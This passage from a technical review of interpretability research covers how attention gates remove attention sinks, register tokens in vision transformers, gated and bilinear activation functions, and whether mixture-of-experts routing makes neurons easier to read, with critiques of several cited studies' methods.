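where Y is the signal to be gated, X is the layer's input, W is a learned matrix and ⊙ multiplies the entries one by one. They tried it in five positions: on the queries, the keys, the values, the output of each head, and the final output of the attention layer. (Many models also have gates inside their feedforward layers, which act on neurons instead of heads.)

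They trained more than 30 variants of two kinds of model: a mixture of experts with 15 billion parameters, 2.54 billion of them active on each token, and a dense model with 1.7 billion. They also enlarged the mixture of experts in ordinary ways to check whether any benefit came merely from more weights. The table shows results after training on 400 billion tokens. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

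| Change to the model | Added weights | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.026 |
| 48 query heads instead of 32 | 201 million | 5.953 |
| 8 key and value heads instead of 4 | 50 million | 5.979 |
| Four more experts | 400 million | 5.964 |
| Gate on the queries | 201 million | 5.981 |
| Gate on the keys | 25 million | 6.016 |
| Gate on the values | 25 million | 5.820 |
| Gate on the layer's final output | 100 million | 6.017 |
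| Gate on head outputs, one score per number | 201 million | 5.761 |
| Gate on head outputs, one score per head | 1.6 million | 5.792 |

Adding one gate score per head lowered perplexity about three times as much as adding 16 query heads, with less than 1% as many added weights. Gates placed on the keys or the final output, however, hardly helped. In the dense models, Qiu and colleagues narrowed the feedforward layers to compensate for the gate's weights. After 3.5 trillion tokens of training, perplexity was still lower with the gate, at 6.130 compared with 6.180 without it.

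Not all of this improvement comes from letting heads do nothing. A standard head multiplies its input by a value matrix and then by an output matrix, with only the averaging over tokens in between. The two matrices therefore act as one matrix of limited expressiveness, and adding a nonlinear step between them makes the layer more capable. One such step, rescaling each head's output to a standard size, lowered perplexity to 5.847 with no gate and almost no new weights. A gate could therefore improve a model without removing its sinks.

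### Which gates removed the sink?

Qiu and colleagues measured attention to the first token in the original mixture of experts and six gated versions.

| Gate | Attention to first token | Average gate score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | – |
| On head outputs, one score per number | 4.8% | 0.116 |
| On head outputs, one score per head | 7.3% | 0.172 |
| On head outputs, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 0.271 |
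| On the values | 29.7% | 0.221 |
| On head outputs, the same for every input | 36.4% | 0.335 |
| On head outputs, never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 0.653 |

The gate that produced the fall to 4.8% had 201 million weights, but one with 1.6 million did nearly as well. Both gates give each head its own scores, compute those scores from the current token, and can close almost completely. Versions that lacked one of these properties still had considerable sinks.

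The last row best separates the effect of the amount of freedom from the effect of its kind. The gate in that row has as many weights as the most successful one, but it can reduce a head's output by at most half. It left the attention sink almost intact, so the extra weights alone can't explain the improvement.

Qiu and colleagues don't report first-token attention for the models with more heads or experts. Those models probably kept their sinks, because their heads still had no direct way to output nothing, but the perplexity comparison doesn't show this. The dense models provide some further evidence that the gate, rather than extra parameters, removes the sink. Qiu and colleagues report no sink in the gated dense models, which had the same total number of parameters as the ungated ones.

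A gate on the values fails because it depends only on the token being read, so it has the same setting for every later token that reads it. Suppose a head should copy a name when the next word is a pronoun and do nothing otherwise. Closing the gate on the name would prevent the head from copying it when needed, and leaving the gate open wouldn't help the head do nothing elsewhere.

Value gates can also reduce interference. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, points out that a value can carry interference from features in superposition, and that averaging values passes it on. Wang trained models with 10 million to 350 million parameters, giving some a spare slot for doing nothing, some a value gate for filtering, and some both. Value gates alone left the sink in place, while mechanisms controlled by the current token removed it.

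At 10 million parameters, the slot lowered the loss by 0.0185, and adding a value gate based on each value's content lowered it by another 0.0036. At 350 million, the slot lowered the loss by 0.0103 and the gate by another 0.0089. The slot's improvement at 350 million has a standard error of 0.0084, so we can't tell much about how its benefit changes at that size. But someone who studied only small models could easily conclude that gates help only by letting heads do nothing.

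Rizwan and colleagues did not reproduce the effect of gating on sinks in models with about a million parameters. However, they removed almost all of the sink by changing the training objective while keeping the architecture the same. Their models are thousands of times smaller than those of Qiu and colleagues, so these results don't refute the earlier one, but they show that a gate doesn't work in every setting and that sinks depend on what the model learns to do. Wang cites a 7-billion-parameter model, trained by Sun and colleagues, in which a gate computed from the current token eliminated sinks. Gating is also used in practice. Qiu and colleagues report that the Qwen3-Next models have the output gate, and Rizwan and colleagues report that some attention layers in Kimi K3 have it too.

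### The gate takes over the sink's job

In the gated model of Qiu and colleagues, the numbers in the heads' outputs had an average size of 0.71 before gating and 0.05 after. The gated outputs were about as large as those of the model without a gate, so the heads contributed roughly as much to the residual stream in both models. This suggests that the gate replaced the first-token sink as the way to keep unneeded outputs small.

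There is some direct evidence that a separate place for this job makes circuits easier to read. Gao and colleagues found that adding spare slots to some of their weight-sparse transformers made the attention circuits cleaner, with little effect on the loss.

In their circuit for nested lists, a slot also serves as a threshold. After one head has averaged the signal for open brackets, a later head has to turn that average into a yes-or-no answer. The deeper the nesting, the higher the scores this head gives to the tokens it can see. Suppose it sees ten tokens with equal scores, and the slot scores 6. If the tokens each score 0, together they get only 2.4% of the attention weight, and the head outputs almost nothing. If they each score 8, they get 98.7%, and the head signals that the list is nested. Someone who knows the slot's score can therefore work out when the head will respond.

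### Background patches as scratch space

Image models also perform a function that has no dedicated place in the network. A vision transformer divides an image into small squares called patches and treats each one as a token. Most vision transformers also have a class token, which gathers information about the whole image. A map of the class token's attention often shows which parts of the image the model is using, but in many models a few bright spots in the background dominate the map.

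In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced these spots in the model DINOv2 to about 2% of the patch tokens, whose vectors were roughly ten times as long as the others. Most were in uniform areas such as the sky, where a patch looks like its neighbours and so adds little information. A probe could identify a patch's position from 41.7% of the normal tokens but only 22.8% of the long ones. But the long tokens were much better for classifying the whole image. Given one randomly chosen token, a classifier identified the type of aircraft in a picture 79.1% of the time if the token was long and 17.1% if it was normal.

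Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model was reusing uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. They therefore added register tokens, which correspond to no part of the image and which the model discards at the end. One register was enough to remove the visible spots, though they used four in most experiments. DINOv2's accuracy on the image collection ImageNet rose from 84.3% to 84.8%. A method that finds objects using the model's internal features improved much more, from 35.3% to 55.4% on one set of photographs. With another model, OpenCLIP, that method's score fell from 38.8% to 37.1%.

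Registers add very few parameters. The smallest version of *ViT-5* (2026), a vision transformer that includes four registers by default, uses 384 numbers per token, so its registers add 1,536 parameters to a model with 22 million.

Registers don't need training. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found that fewer than ten neurons in one layer of an OpenCLIP model were mainly responsible for the long tokens. They added an extra token of all zeros to a trained model. For each of these neurons, they copied its highest activation to the extra token and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The long vector then appeared in the extra token instead of in the image.

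In DINOv2, this raised the score for finding objects from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of a version trained with registers. In OpenCLIP, it made almost no difference to that score, but the attention maps matched the outlines of objects better. OpenCLIP still needed the neurons' output, because its accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 20% when Jiang and colleagues set the neurons to zero without providing another place for that output. The improvement thus came from moving a function the model had already learned, with no added freedom during training.

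### Do all vision transformers need registers?

Darcet and colleagues found long tokens only in the three largest of six sizes of DINOv2. Two later studies found them in small models too. One of them, *Registers in Small Vision Transformers* (Bach, Bakker and colleagues, 2025), found them in a small version of DeiT-III. Registers made the attention maps easier to interpret but only partly removed the problem, and performance improved modestly.

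Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, tested the original claims on a wider range of models. They confirmed that registers clean up the attention maps of DINOv2, the only model they studied that had a released version with registers. They also confirmed that, in several models, long tokens were in repetitive parts of the image and carried more information about the whole image than normal tokens.

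Other claims held only for some models. A small OpenCLIP model had at least as many long tokens as a much larger one, so size alone doesn't determine whether they appear. Bright spots in the attention map also didn't always correspond to long tokens. In the large version of DINOv2, a patch could receive a lot of attention even though its vector had an ordinary length. In the giant version, which Darcet and colleagues had studied most closely, high attention and long vectors nearly always coincided.

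The scratch-space explanation fits worst in models that process an image at several resolutions. In one of these, PVT, long tokens weren't in repetitive areas, and they were worse than normal tokens for classifying the image. A probe could recover their position every time. Baxevanakis and colleagues consider the cause of long tokens an open question, even where registers remove them.

### One pattern, two functions

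Sinks in vision transformers can also serve different purposes. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) distinguish sinks that let a head do nothing from sinks that broadcast the same information to many tokens. Both look like a bright vertical stripe in a table of attention weights, but the sink's value vector is close to zero in the first case and of ordinary size in the second.

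To check this distinction, Fesser and colleagues changed the sinks' values in trained models. Setting the value to zero made little difference for a do-nothing sink but substantially changed the model's output for a broadcasting one. Replacing a broadcasting sink's value with that of a sink from another image had a much smaller effect. Much of what these sinks broadcast therefore seems to be the same for every image, which counts somewhat against the idea that they store information about the current image.

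A gate replaces only the sinks that do nothing. When Fesser and colleagues trained a vision transformer with output gates, the average number of do-nothing sinks per image fell from 0.25 to zero, but the number of broadcasting sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80, so the gated model had more sinks overall. Registers didn't eliminate either kind. In a version of DINOv2 with registers, most of the sinks moved to the registers, where some did nothing and others broadcast.

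Fesser and colleagues then gave broadcasting its own route, which computes one summary of the image and adds it to every token through a gate. In a small test model, adding the route alone changed almost nothing, and one token still received up to 91% of the attention. Broadcasting moved to the new route only when they also penalised attention layers for sending the same update to every token. The maximum then fell to 6%, while the error on the task stayed about the same.

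In the full-sized model, adding the route and the penalty to the gates cut the number of broadcasting sinks from 3.80 to 0.53 per image, and accuracy on ImageNet was 60.6%, against 60.2% for the original model. Without the gates, the route and penalty left the fewest broadcasting sinks, 0.04 per image, but also gave the lowest accuracy, 54.9%. Giving a function its own place helps only if the model uses that place, and forcing it to can reduce accuracy.

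### From a clean map to an explanation

Removing a sink can make attention weights misleading in a new way. In an ordinary model, heavy attention to the first token is a clue that a head is doing nothing. In a gated model, a head could put 90% of its attention on a person's name while its gate is at 0.01. The head would look as if it were using the name, although it was contributing almost nothing. To see what the head adds, we have to multiply its attention weights by the values and the gate.

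We also have to explain what makes the gate open. In the large model of Qiu and colleagues, each attention layer has 32 gate scores per token if there is one for each head, and 4,096 if there is one for each number in the heads' outputs. The smaller gate achieves most of the same reduction in sinks and perplexity, and each of its scores is simply how much of a head's output gets through. It is probably the better choice for legibility, but Qiu and colleagues didn't test whether either gate helps people predict what a head will do.

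In vision models, cleaner attention maps can suggest where to look for a mistake. Jiang and colleagues added an untrained register to the image encoder of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. When they asked about the man closest to the camera, the cleaned-up map showed the model attending to the wrong part of the picture. This could explain a wrong answer, but confirming it would require changing the attention and checking whether the answer changes.

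Jiang and colleagues did run such a test on the neurons behind the long tokens. If these neurons make a patch lose its local information, activating them on a patch that contains writing should stop the model from reading it. They tried this on photographs of objects with misleading words written on them. The words had caused the image model CLIP to misidentify the object 50.5% of the time, and the intervention reduced this to 7.5%. An explanation based only on what the neurons respond to would probably have left out this role, because they don't detect any particular thing in the image.

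## Do gates and other activation functions make neurons easier to read?

Most current language models have a gate on every feedforward neuron. As a side effect, the gate lets a neuron subtract its output vector as well as add it, which affects how easy the neuron is to read.

### How a gated neuron works

An ordinary neuron compares the residual stream with one list of weights. A gated neuron compares it with two lists and multiplies the results. In the most common version, SwiGLU, each neuron adds this vector to the stream:

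Swish(g·x) · (u·x) · w

Here x is the rescaled residual stream, g and u are the two lists of incoming weights, and w is the neuron's fixed output vector. Swish(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is a smooth threshold similar to ReLU.

*The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 all use SwiGLU, and that the reasons for its good performance are still poorly understood. Google's Gemma models use a close variant with a slightly different threshold.

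The gate increases the number of weights in the first section's layer of 2,048 neurons from 2.1 million to 3.1 million. To stay at 2.1 million, a designer would have to cut the layer to 1,365 neurons. For the same number of weights, a gated layer therefore has fewer neurons, and each does something more complicated.

### One neuron, two directions

A ReLU neuron can only add its output vector or do nothing. A gated neuron has four cases, depending on the signs of its two inputs. Swish(3) is about 2.86 and Swish(−1) is about −0.27, which gives these examples:

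| Gate input g·x | Other input u·x | Activation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 | Adds w strongly |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 | Subtracts w strongly |
| −1 | 2 | −0.54 | Subtracts w weakly |
| −1 | −2 | 0.54 | Adds w weakly |

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes a neuron in the language model OLMo-7B that adjusts the probability of the word "when". Its gate opens if the residual stream doesn't already point towards "when". If words about time are likely, the neuron then makes "when" more probable. Otherwise, its activation has the opposite sign and makes "when" less probable.

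A neuron's positive and negative activations can also have unrelated effects, so Cammarata and other researchers describe each sign, or pole, separately. Reading the wrong pole can be misleading. Shone and Dunlap found that the Llama neuron that adds "John" does so through its negative activations, because only those occur with the gate open. Someone who looked up which words w promotes would see the opposite of what the neuron writes.

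The labels "positive" and "negative" are partly arbitrary. If we reverse the signs of both u and w, the neuron does the same thing, but its positive and negative poles swap. A description of a pole therefore has to specify whether the neuron is adding or subtracting, and what.

### Double negatives

The last row of the table is a double-negative activation. Both inputs are negative, so their product is positive and the neuron adds w even though its gate is nearly closed. These activations are usually weak because Swish never falls below about −0.28, but the other input has no such limit. With a gate input of −1 and another input of −10, the activation is about 2.7.

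A gated neuron can be easier to read when it suppresses a word than when it promotes it. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool that shows example texts for each combination of signs of a neuron's two inputs. Gerstner and Schütze used it on a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector promotes "again". They expected the two inputs usually to have the same sign, because both lists of incoming weights point away from "again", but in 67.7% of activations the gate was open and the second input was negative. The strongest of these came before words such as "meanwhile", "instead" and "later", where the neuron suppressed "again". When both inputs were positive, they found no pattern.

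Double negatives, in which both of the neuron's inputs are negative, made up 17.3% of the activations. The strongest of them were closely related to "again", and many were on the word "once", as in "once again". In these cases the stream already leans towards "again", which makes both inputs negative, and the neuron strengthens that prediction. A tool that recorded only the largest positive and negative activations would have missed this role, as would a description of the positive activations based on the strongest ones, because activations are also positive, and much stronger, when both inputs are positive.

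Other experiments suggest that negative inputs matter beyond this one neuron. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* studies a small set of neurons whose inputs have an unusual statistical distribution. Setting only the negative inputs to these neurons' activation function to zero made the model much worse at grammar. Doing the same to a much larger set of other neurons, chosen to cause a similar overall loss, left grammar largely intact but did more harm on tests of other abilities. Tigges and colleagues also used double-negative activations to restore reasoning in their experiments on removing weak activations. A rule that ignores everything below a certain strength could therefore remove something the model needs.

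### Checking the same thing twice

A gate could also make a neuron more selective. Gerstner and Schütze compared the weights of neurons in 12 gated models and found that g and u were nearly perpendicular in most of them. In some of the neurons they examined closely, g and u still represented the same concept, which they call double checking. Two perpendicular directions can do this because both can be fairly close to a third. For example, the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are each at 45° to (1, 1).

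Suppose a gated neuron has g = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1), and an ungated ReLU neuron has weights (1, 1). For the input (2, 2), which matches both g and u, the gated neuron's activation is about 3.5 and the ungated one's is 4. For (2, 0), which matches only g, the gated neuron gives 0 while the ungated one gives 2. The gate has removed a partial match that might have come from interference between features. But for (2, −2), the gated neuron gives about −3.5 while the ungated one gives 0. The multiplication makes positive activations more selective but adds negative ones that also need explaining.

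The weights alone can reveal some of what gated neurons do. Gerstner and Schütze compared each neuron's incoming weights with its output vector to see whether it strengthens a direction it detects, removes it or writes something else. In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of the neurons write along a direction similar to one they detect, and in some early and middle layers half of them do. More than 80% of these neurons strengthen a direction or its opposite, whichever is present, when a separate condition opens the gate. One such neuron in OLMo-7B makes "well" more likely after "Oh".

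This classification covers every neuron without running the model on any text, but it is coarse. The case studies are also a favorable sample, because the researchers picked neurons from the last layers that they expected to be readable. Even a clear interpretation of a neuron's weights can mislead researchers about how often each pole is active, as happened with the "again" neuron.

### SoLU and the features it hid

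Gates became common because they improve performance, and any effect on legibility was accidental. A few months before they published their toy models, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to design an activation function that would make neurons readable. They replaced the usual function with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

where x is the list of inputs to all the neurons in a layer. The usual function, GELU, is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x), so each neuron in effect has a gate that depends only on its own input. In SoLU, the neurons compete. The inputs (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), so strong neurons suppress weak ones. The inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) stay almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size. A network therefore loses less of a feature if it puts the feature in one neuron than if it spreads it over many.

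On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary ones that were 30% to 50% smaller. The researchers recovered the lost performance by following SoLU with a normalization step, which rescales the whole list of activations to a standard size. With this step, models with 10 million to 50 billion parameters performed about as well as ordinary models of the same size.

To test how easy neurons were to read, people looked at text that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which model it came from. They had one or two minutes to find a single rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of neurons for which they found such a rule rose from about 35% to 60%. Neurons in the first layers, which the researchers had barely been able to interpret before, became much easier to understand. For example, one neuron responded to the word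 "die" in German, another to "die" in Dutch, and a third to "die" in Afrikaans.

In the largest model, which had 64 layers, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. The researchers didn't know why, but suggested that its neurons might represent concepts too sophisticated to recognise in two minutes. A 16-layer model with the normalization step but no SoLU scored about halfway between the other two, so SoLU didn't cause all of the improvement.

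The normalization step also brought back much of what SoLU had suppressed. For example, the input vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, −2, 2, −2) have equal length. SoLU turns the first into about (3.79, 0, 0, 0) and the second into about (0.98, −0.02, 0.98, −0.02), so the feature spread over several neurons becomes much weaker. Normalization then subtracts the average and rescales, giving about (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) and (1, −1, 1, −1), which again have equal length. Researchers who look at the neurons before normalization see mostly the single-neuron feature, but the rest of the model receives both at full strength.

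Elhage and colleagues found signs that real models did this. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. Far more of the weak activations were on unrelated text after normalization than before. The check was informal, and the researcher knew which examples were which, but the difference was striking. The team concluded that SoLU had made some features easier to read and probably made others harder to find.

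They later became more pessimistic about their legibility test as well. The test used only the strongest activations, and a neuron can respond to one kind of input when strongly active but to a mix of inputs the rest of the time. SoLU directly encourages a few activations to be large, so it could improve the score without making the neurons' weaker activity easier to read.

Any design that rewards readable units can raise a legibility score while the total amount of unexplained computation stays the same. Training still minimises prediction error, so if useful features don't fit the readable units, the network can reduce its error by carrying them in some other form. To detect this, researchers would have to examine both weak and strong activations at the point where later layers take them as input. They would also have to measure how much worse the model becomes when they keep only the part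 they can explain.

### Dropping the threshold

Bilinear layers take a different approach. They keep the multiplication in a gated neuron but drop the threshold, so each neuron adds

(g·x) · (u·x) · w

*Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) credits the idea of using these layers for interpretability to a 2023 proposal by Lee Sharkey. A threshold makes it hard to work out from the weights what a whole layer does, because the answer depends on which neurons are active. Without one, the layer's output is a fixed sum of products of pairs of inputs. For any direction d in the residual stream, the amount the layer adds along d is

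Σₖ (d·wₖ)(gₖ·x)(uₖ·x) = xᵀQx

where k runs over the neurons and Q is a table with one weight for each pair of inputs. Stacking the tables for all the outputs gives a three-dimensional array, or third-order tensor, that describes the whole layer.

Since the order of the two inputs in a pair doesn't matter, we can make Q symmetric. A standard method called eigendecomposition then rewrites the result as

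xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(eᵢ·x)²

The directions eᵢ are perpendicular, and λᵢ is how strongly eᵢ raises or lowers the output. For a neuron that multiplies x₁ by x₂, the directions are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with strengths of ½ and −½. The output is positive when the inputs have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs.

*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) found that a few such directions accounted for much of each output and were interpretable in toy tasks, image classifiers and language models. The small number matters because a residual stream of 512 numbers could have 512 such directions for every output, which would be no easier to read than the neurons. The paper also reports that bilinear layers perform competitively and can directly replace the usual ones. As with weight sparsity, constraints during training seem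 to help. *Weight-based Decomposition* found that features became easier to interpret with noise in training and with weight decay, which keeps weights small.

This kind of analysis doesn't depend on a sample of text, so it could reveal a response to an input that almost never occurs. But it describes directions instead of neurons, and the neurons may be harder to read. Without a threshold, inputs of −3 and −2 give a neuron the same activation as 3 and 2. The formula also covers only one layer. A second bilinear layer multiplies pairs of the first layer's outputs, so its outputs contain products of four inputs, and a third layer's contain products of eight. Attention and normalization between the layers complicate the calculation further.

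### The missing comparison

None of this shows whether gated neurons are easier to read than ungated ones. Gerstner and Schütze found that neurons which remove a direction they detect are mostly in the late layers of gated models, while earlier research found them mostly in the early layers of GPT-2, which has no gates. But GPT-2 also differs from the newer models in its training data and much of its design, so gates may not explain the difference. The same problem affects any comparison between Cammarata's 90% and the low scores from 2023, which came from ungated models.

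Controlled experiments have mostly measured performance. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) compares SwiGLU with a gate whose response peaks and then falls instead of continuing to rise. In pairs of models with 9 million and 30 million parameters, the results differed by about 0.1%, and each gate did better at one size. Yet suppressing large gate values in an already trained SwiGLU model made it worse. Networks apparently adapt during training to whichever gate they have, so designers may be able to choose a gate that makes neurons easier to read without losing much performance, at least in very small models.

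A direct test would train gated and ungated models on the same data, with the same number of weights, and compare them at equal loss. It would also have to account for how many descriptions each model needs. In the earlier example, the 1,365 gated neurons have 2,730 poles to describe, a third more than the 2,048 ReLU neurons that the same number of weights would allow. There would be more descriptions to read even if each pole were easier to describe than a ReLU neuron.

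## Are the parts of mixture-of-experts models easier to interpret?

The gates described so far act on single neurons or attention heads. A mixture-of-experts layer gates whole subnetworks, called experts, and most of them stay off for any given token. If each expert handled one kind of text, people could interpret a model expert by expert instead of neuron by neuron. Researchers disagree about whether experts work this way, and some of the interpretability they have found may come from how the router assigns tokens to experts.

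### How a router chooses experts

A router is usually a matrix R with one row for each expert. Multiplying R by the token's rescaled residual stream x gives every expert a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights:

gᵢ = exp(Rᵢ·x) / Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ·x)

The layer runs only the k experts with the largest weights and adds up their outputs:

y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x), over the k chosen experts

Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their weights are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If k is 2, the output is 0.64E₁(x) + 0.24E₂(x), and the other two experts don't run. Some models rescale the chosen weights to sum to 1, giving 0.73 and 0.27.

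A model's total parameters are all the weights it contains, and its active parameters are those it uses on one token. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) compares models including OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. OLMoE has 7 billion total parameters and about 1 billion active ones, and runs 8 of the 64 experts in each layer on each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion total parameters and 3 billion active ones, and runs 8 of 128 experts. The share of parameters that are active is usually larger than the share of experts that run, because attention layers and some other parts run on every token.

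### Why balancing can scatter a subject

Left alone, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Those experts get more training, so they improve and attract still more tokens, while the others go to waste. Uneven use also slows the model down when the experts sit on different chips. Designers therefore often add a load-balancing loss:

N Σᵢ fᵢpᵢ

Here N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and pᵢ is the average weight the router gives it.

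The effect depends on which tokens go into the averages. Suppose a layer has four experts and sends each token to one of them. Two experts split the computer code equally, and the other two split the prose equally. In a batch that is half code and half prose, every fᵢ and pᵢ is 1/4, so the loss is 1, the value for perfect balance. In a batch of pure code, fᵢ and pᵢ are 1/2 for the two code experts and 0 for the others, so the loss is 2. The penalty then pushes the router to spread code over all four experts.

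This happens in practice because training software often computes the loss on small portions of a batch, each with only a few texts. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, compared this method with balancing over a much larger part of the batch. With small portions, no expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15 on code, mathematics or English literature. With the larger part, many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics, and the model tended to use the same experts for different Chinese-language collections.

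The change also improved performance, lowering perplexity from 5.78 to 5.60 in a model with 15 billion parameters. To check whether the benefit came from averaging over more tokens, Qiu and colleagues trained a smaller model with balancing based on a small random sample from the whole batch. It did almost as well as with whole-batch balancing, so the variety of the texts mattered more than the number of tokens. Switching to the looser rule partway through training helped less, probably because routing patterns settle early.

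Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) offer a theoretical explanation in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. In their simplified model, each token's vector is the sum of a shared direction μ and a part specific to that token. They prove that when the balancing loss is close to its minimum, μ adds nearly the same amount to every expert's score, so it has little effect on which experts are chosen. In a batch of pure code, μ would include whatever marks the text as code, so the router would learn not to use a feature that a person might want the experts to specialise in.

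An expert that is used often for one subject may also do other work, so these frequencies don't show how easy it is to interpret. Balancing also doesn't always spread the work evenly. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that in three models, a small group of experts received most of the routing weight on every subject. These experts seemed to handle reasoning structure and syntax, while less-used experts handled specialist knowledge.

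### Superposition with experts

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) adds a router to the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. Each expert e is a copy of that model with its own weight matrix Wᵉ and m hidden dimensions. The router receives the features before they are compressed, so it can send different combinations of features to different experts.

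The earlier example of two features in one dimension shows how this helps. With opposite weights, a dense network failed whenever both features were active. Suppose instead there are three experts with one dimension each. The router sends inputs with only the first feature to one expert, inputs with only the second to another, and inputs with both to the third. With equal weights, the third expert reconstructs the pair exactly, so the network makes no errors. Chaudhari and colleagues found this arrangement in one of their small networks, with a loss of 0.025. The same network with a different starting point sent every input to one expert, with a loss of 0.08.

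However, a dense network with two dimensions could also store both features without error. The three experts have three dimensions in total, although each input uses only one. Whether routing reduces superposition or only adds room therefore depends on whether we compare networks with the same total number of dimensions or the same number used per input.

Chaudhari and colleagues first held the total equal. They gave four networks 100 features and 20 dimensions. One was dense, and the others had 4, 10 or 20 experts, with 5, 2 or 1 dimensions each. To measure superposition, they estimated how many features a network stored per dimension:

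(1/k) Σₑ pₑ‖Wᵉ‖²/m

A fully stored feature adds about 1 to ‖Wᵉ‖², the sum of the squared weights, and pₑ is how much the network uses expert e. Values of the measure above 1 indicate superposition. The dense network had the highest values, and they fell as the number of experts rose. But the paper describes pₑ both as an expert's chance of being chosen and as its average weight, which differ when k, the number of experts run at a time, is above 1. Using the average weight would understate superposition in the networks with 10 and 20 experts, where k was 2 and 5.

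The dense network also had a lower loss at every level of feature sparsity, by roughly 0.03 to 0.08, although the gap narrowed with more experts. It used superposition to store more features than the others could. This comparison therefore doesn't show that experts are cleaner when the networks perform equally well.

In a separate experiment with two or three features, they gave the dense and mixture-of-experts networks the same active size. As they varied how common and how important the last feature was, the dense networks showed the same abrupt changes that Elhage and colleagues had found. The mixture-of-experts networks changed more gradually and usually had less superposition. At intermediate levels of sparsity, neighbouring settings produced varied outcomes, apparently because several solutions had similar losses. But the mixture-of-experts networks had two or three times as many dimensions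 in total as the dense ones, which could explain why their features overlapped less.

Chaudhari and colleagues also use "monosemantic" to mean free of superposition, so every neuron could still mix the features they call monosemantic, as in the rotated network of the second section. Even by their measure, 461 of 1,000 experts in a larger set of toy networks had no monosemantic features.

### Are neurons inside experts easier to read?

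Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested twelve real language models, six with experts and six dense. They used the sparse probes described in the first section to look for 58 properties of tokens, such as being an adjective, belonging to a function definition or appearing in the numerator of a fraction. For each property, they trained probes with 1 to 64 neurons on every layer and, in the models with experts, on every expert, then kept the best.

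They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision (how many of the tokens a probe picks out really have the property) with recall (how many of the tokens with the property it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Herbst and colleagues found that a probe using a single neuron inside an expert often scored almost as well as one using 64. Dense models did noticeably worse with one neuron but caught up as the probes used more. The researchers mostly compared models with similar numbers of active parameters, but OLMoE also beat the dense OLMo-7B, which has about the same total size and seven times as many active parameters. Models with sparser routing also did better. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6% of its experts on each token, scored higher than Mixtral-8x7B, which runs 25%. The researchers conclude that sparse routing makes individual neurons more likely to represent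 single concepts.

The way they chose the best probe makes this conclusion less certain. Multiplying each model's number of layers by its number of experts gives roughly how many probes competed for each property:

| Model | Experts used per token | Share of experts | Competing probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 25% | 260 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 32 | 12.5% | 770 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 12.5% | 1,000 |
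| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 6 of 66 | 9% | 1,800 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 4 of 65 | 6% | 3,100 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6% | 6,100 |

The dense models had only 16 to 36 competing probes each. Models with sparser routing had more chances to produce a high score by luck. Their tests were also smaller, because Herbst and colleagues started with 5,000 tokens for each property and gave an expert's probe only the tokens routed to that expert. With perfectly balanced routing, an expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B would receive about 312 tokens, and a quarter of them, 78, would be used for testing. An expert in Mixtral would have about 312 for testing alone. Scores from smaller tests vary more by chance, so the best of thousands is more likely to be high by luck.

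The filtering can also make the task easier. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert have the property, a probe that always predicts yes gets an F1 of 0.95 without using any neuron. Unless the classes are rebalanced after the filtering, a high score could reflect which tokens the router sent to the expert instead of what the expert's neurons encode.

### How much does the router's sorting explain?

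inneratom-ai looked at this problem using a different measure, which counts a neuron as selective if its strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. Neurons in experts looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. As a control, the study grouped the same tokens using k-means, a standard method that knows nothing about the router's decisions. K-means starts with k points, assigns each token to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of its tokens, and repeats until the groups settle. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective with these groups as with the router's.

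Grouping inputs can make a neuron look easier to interpret without changing the neuron. Suppose a neuron fires on the French word "mais" and on closing brackets in code. It looks polysemantic on a mixture of texts, but on code alone it seems to detect only closing brackets. Almost any method that separates French from code would have this effect.

K-means may be a good substitute because the router does something similar. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick point out that the router only multiplies a token's vector by a matrix, so for two tokens x and x′

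‖Rx − Rx′‖ ≤ ‖R‖·‖x − x′‖

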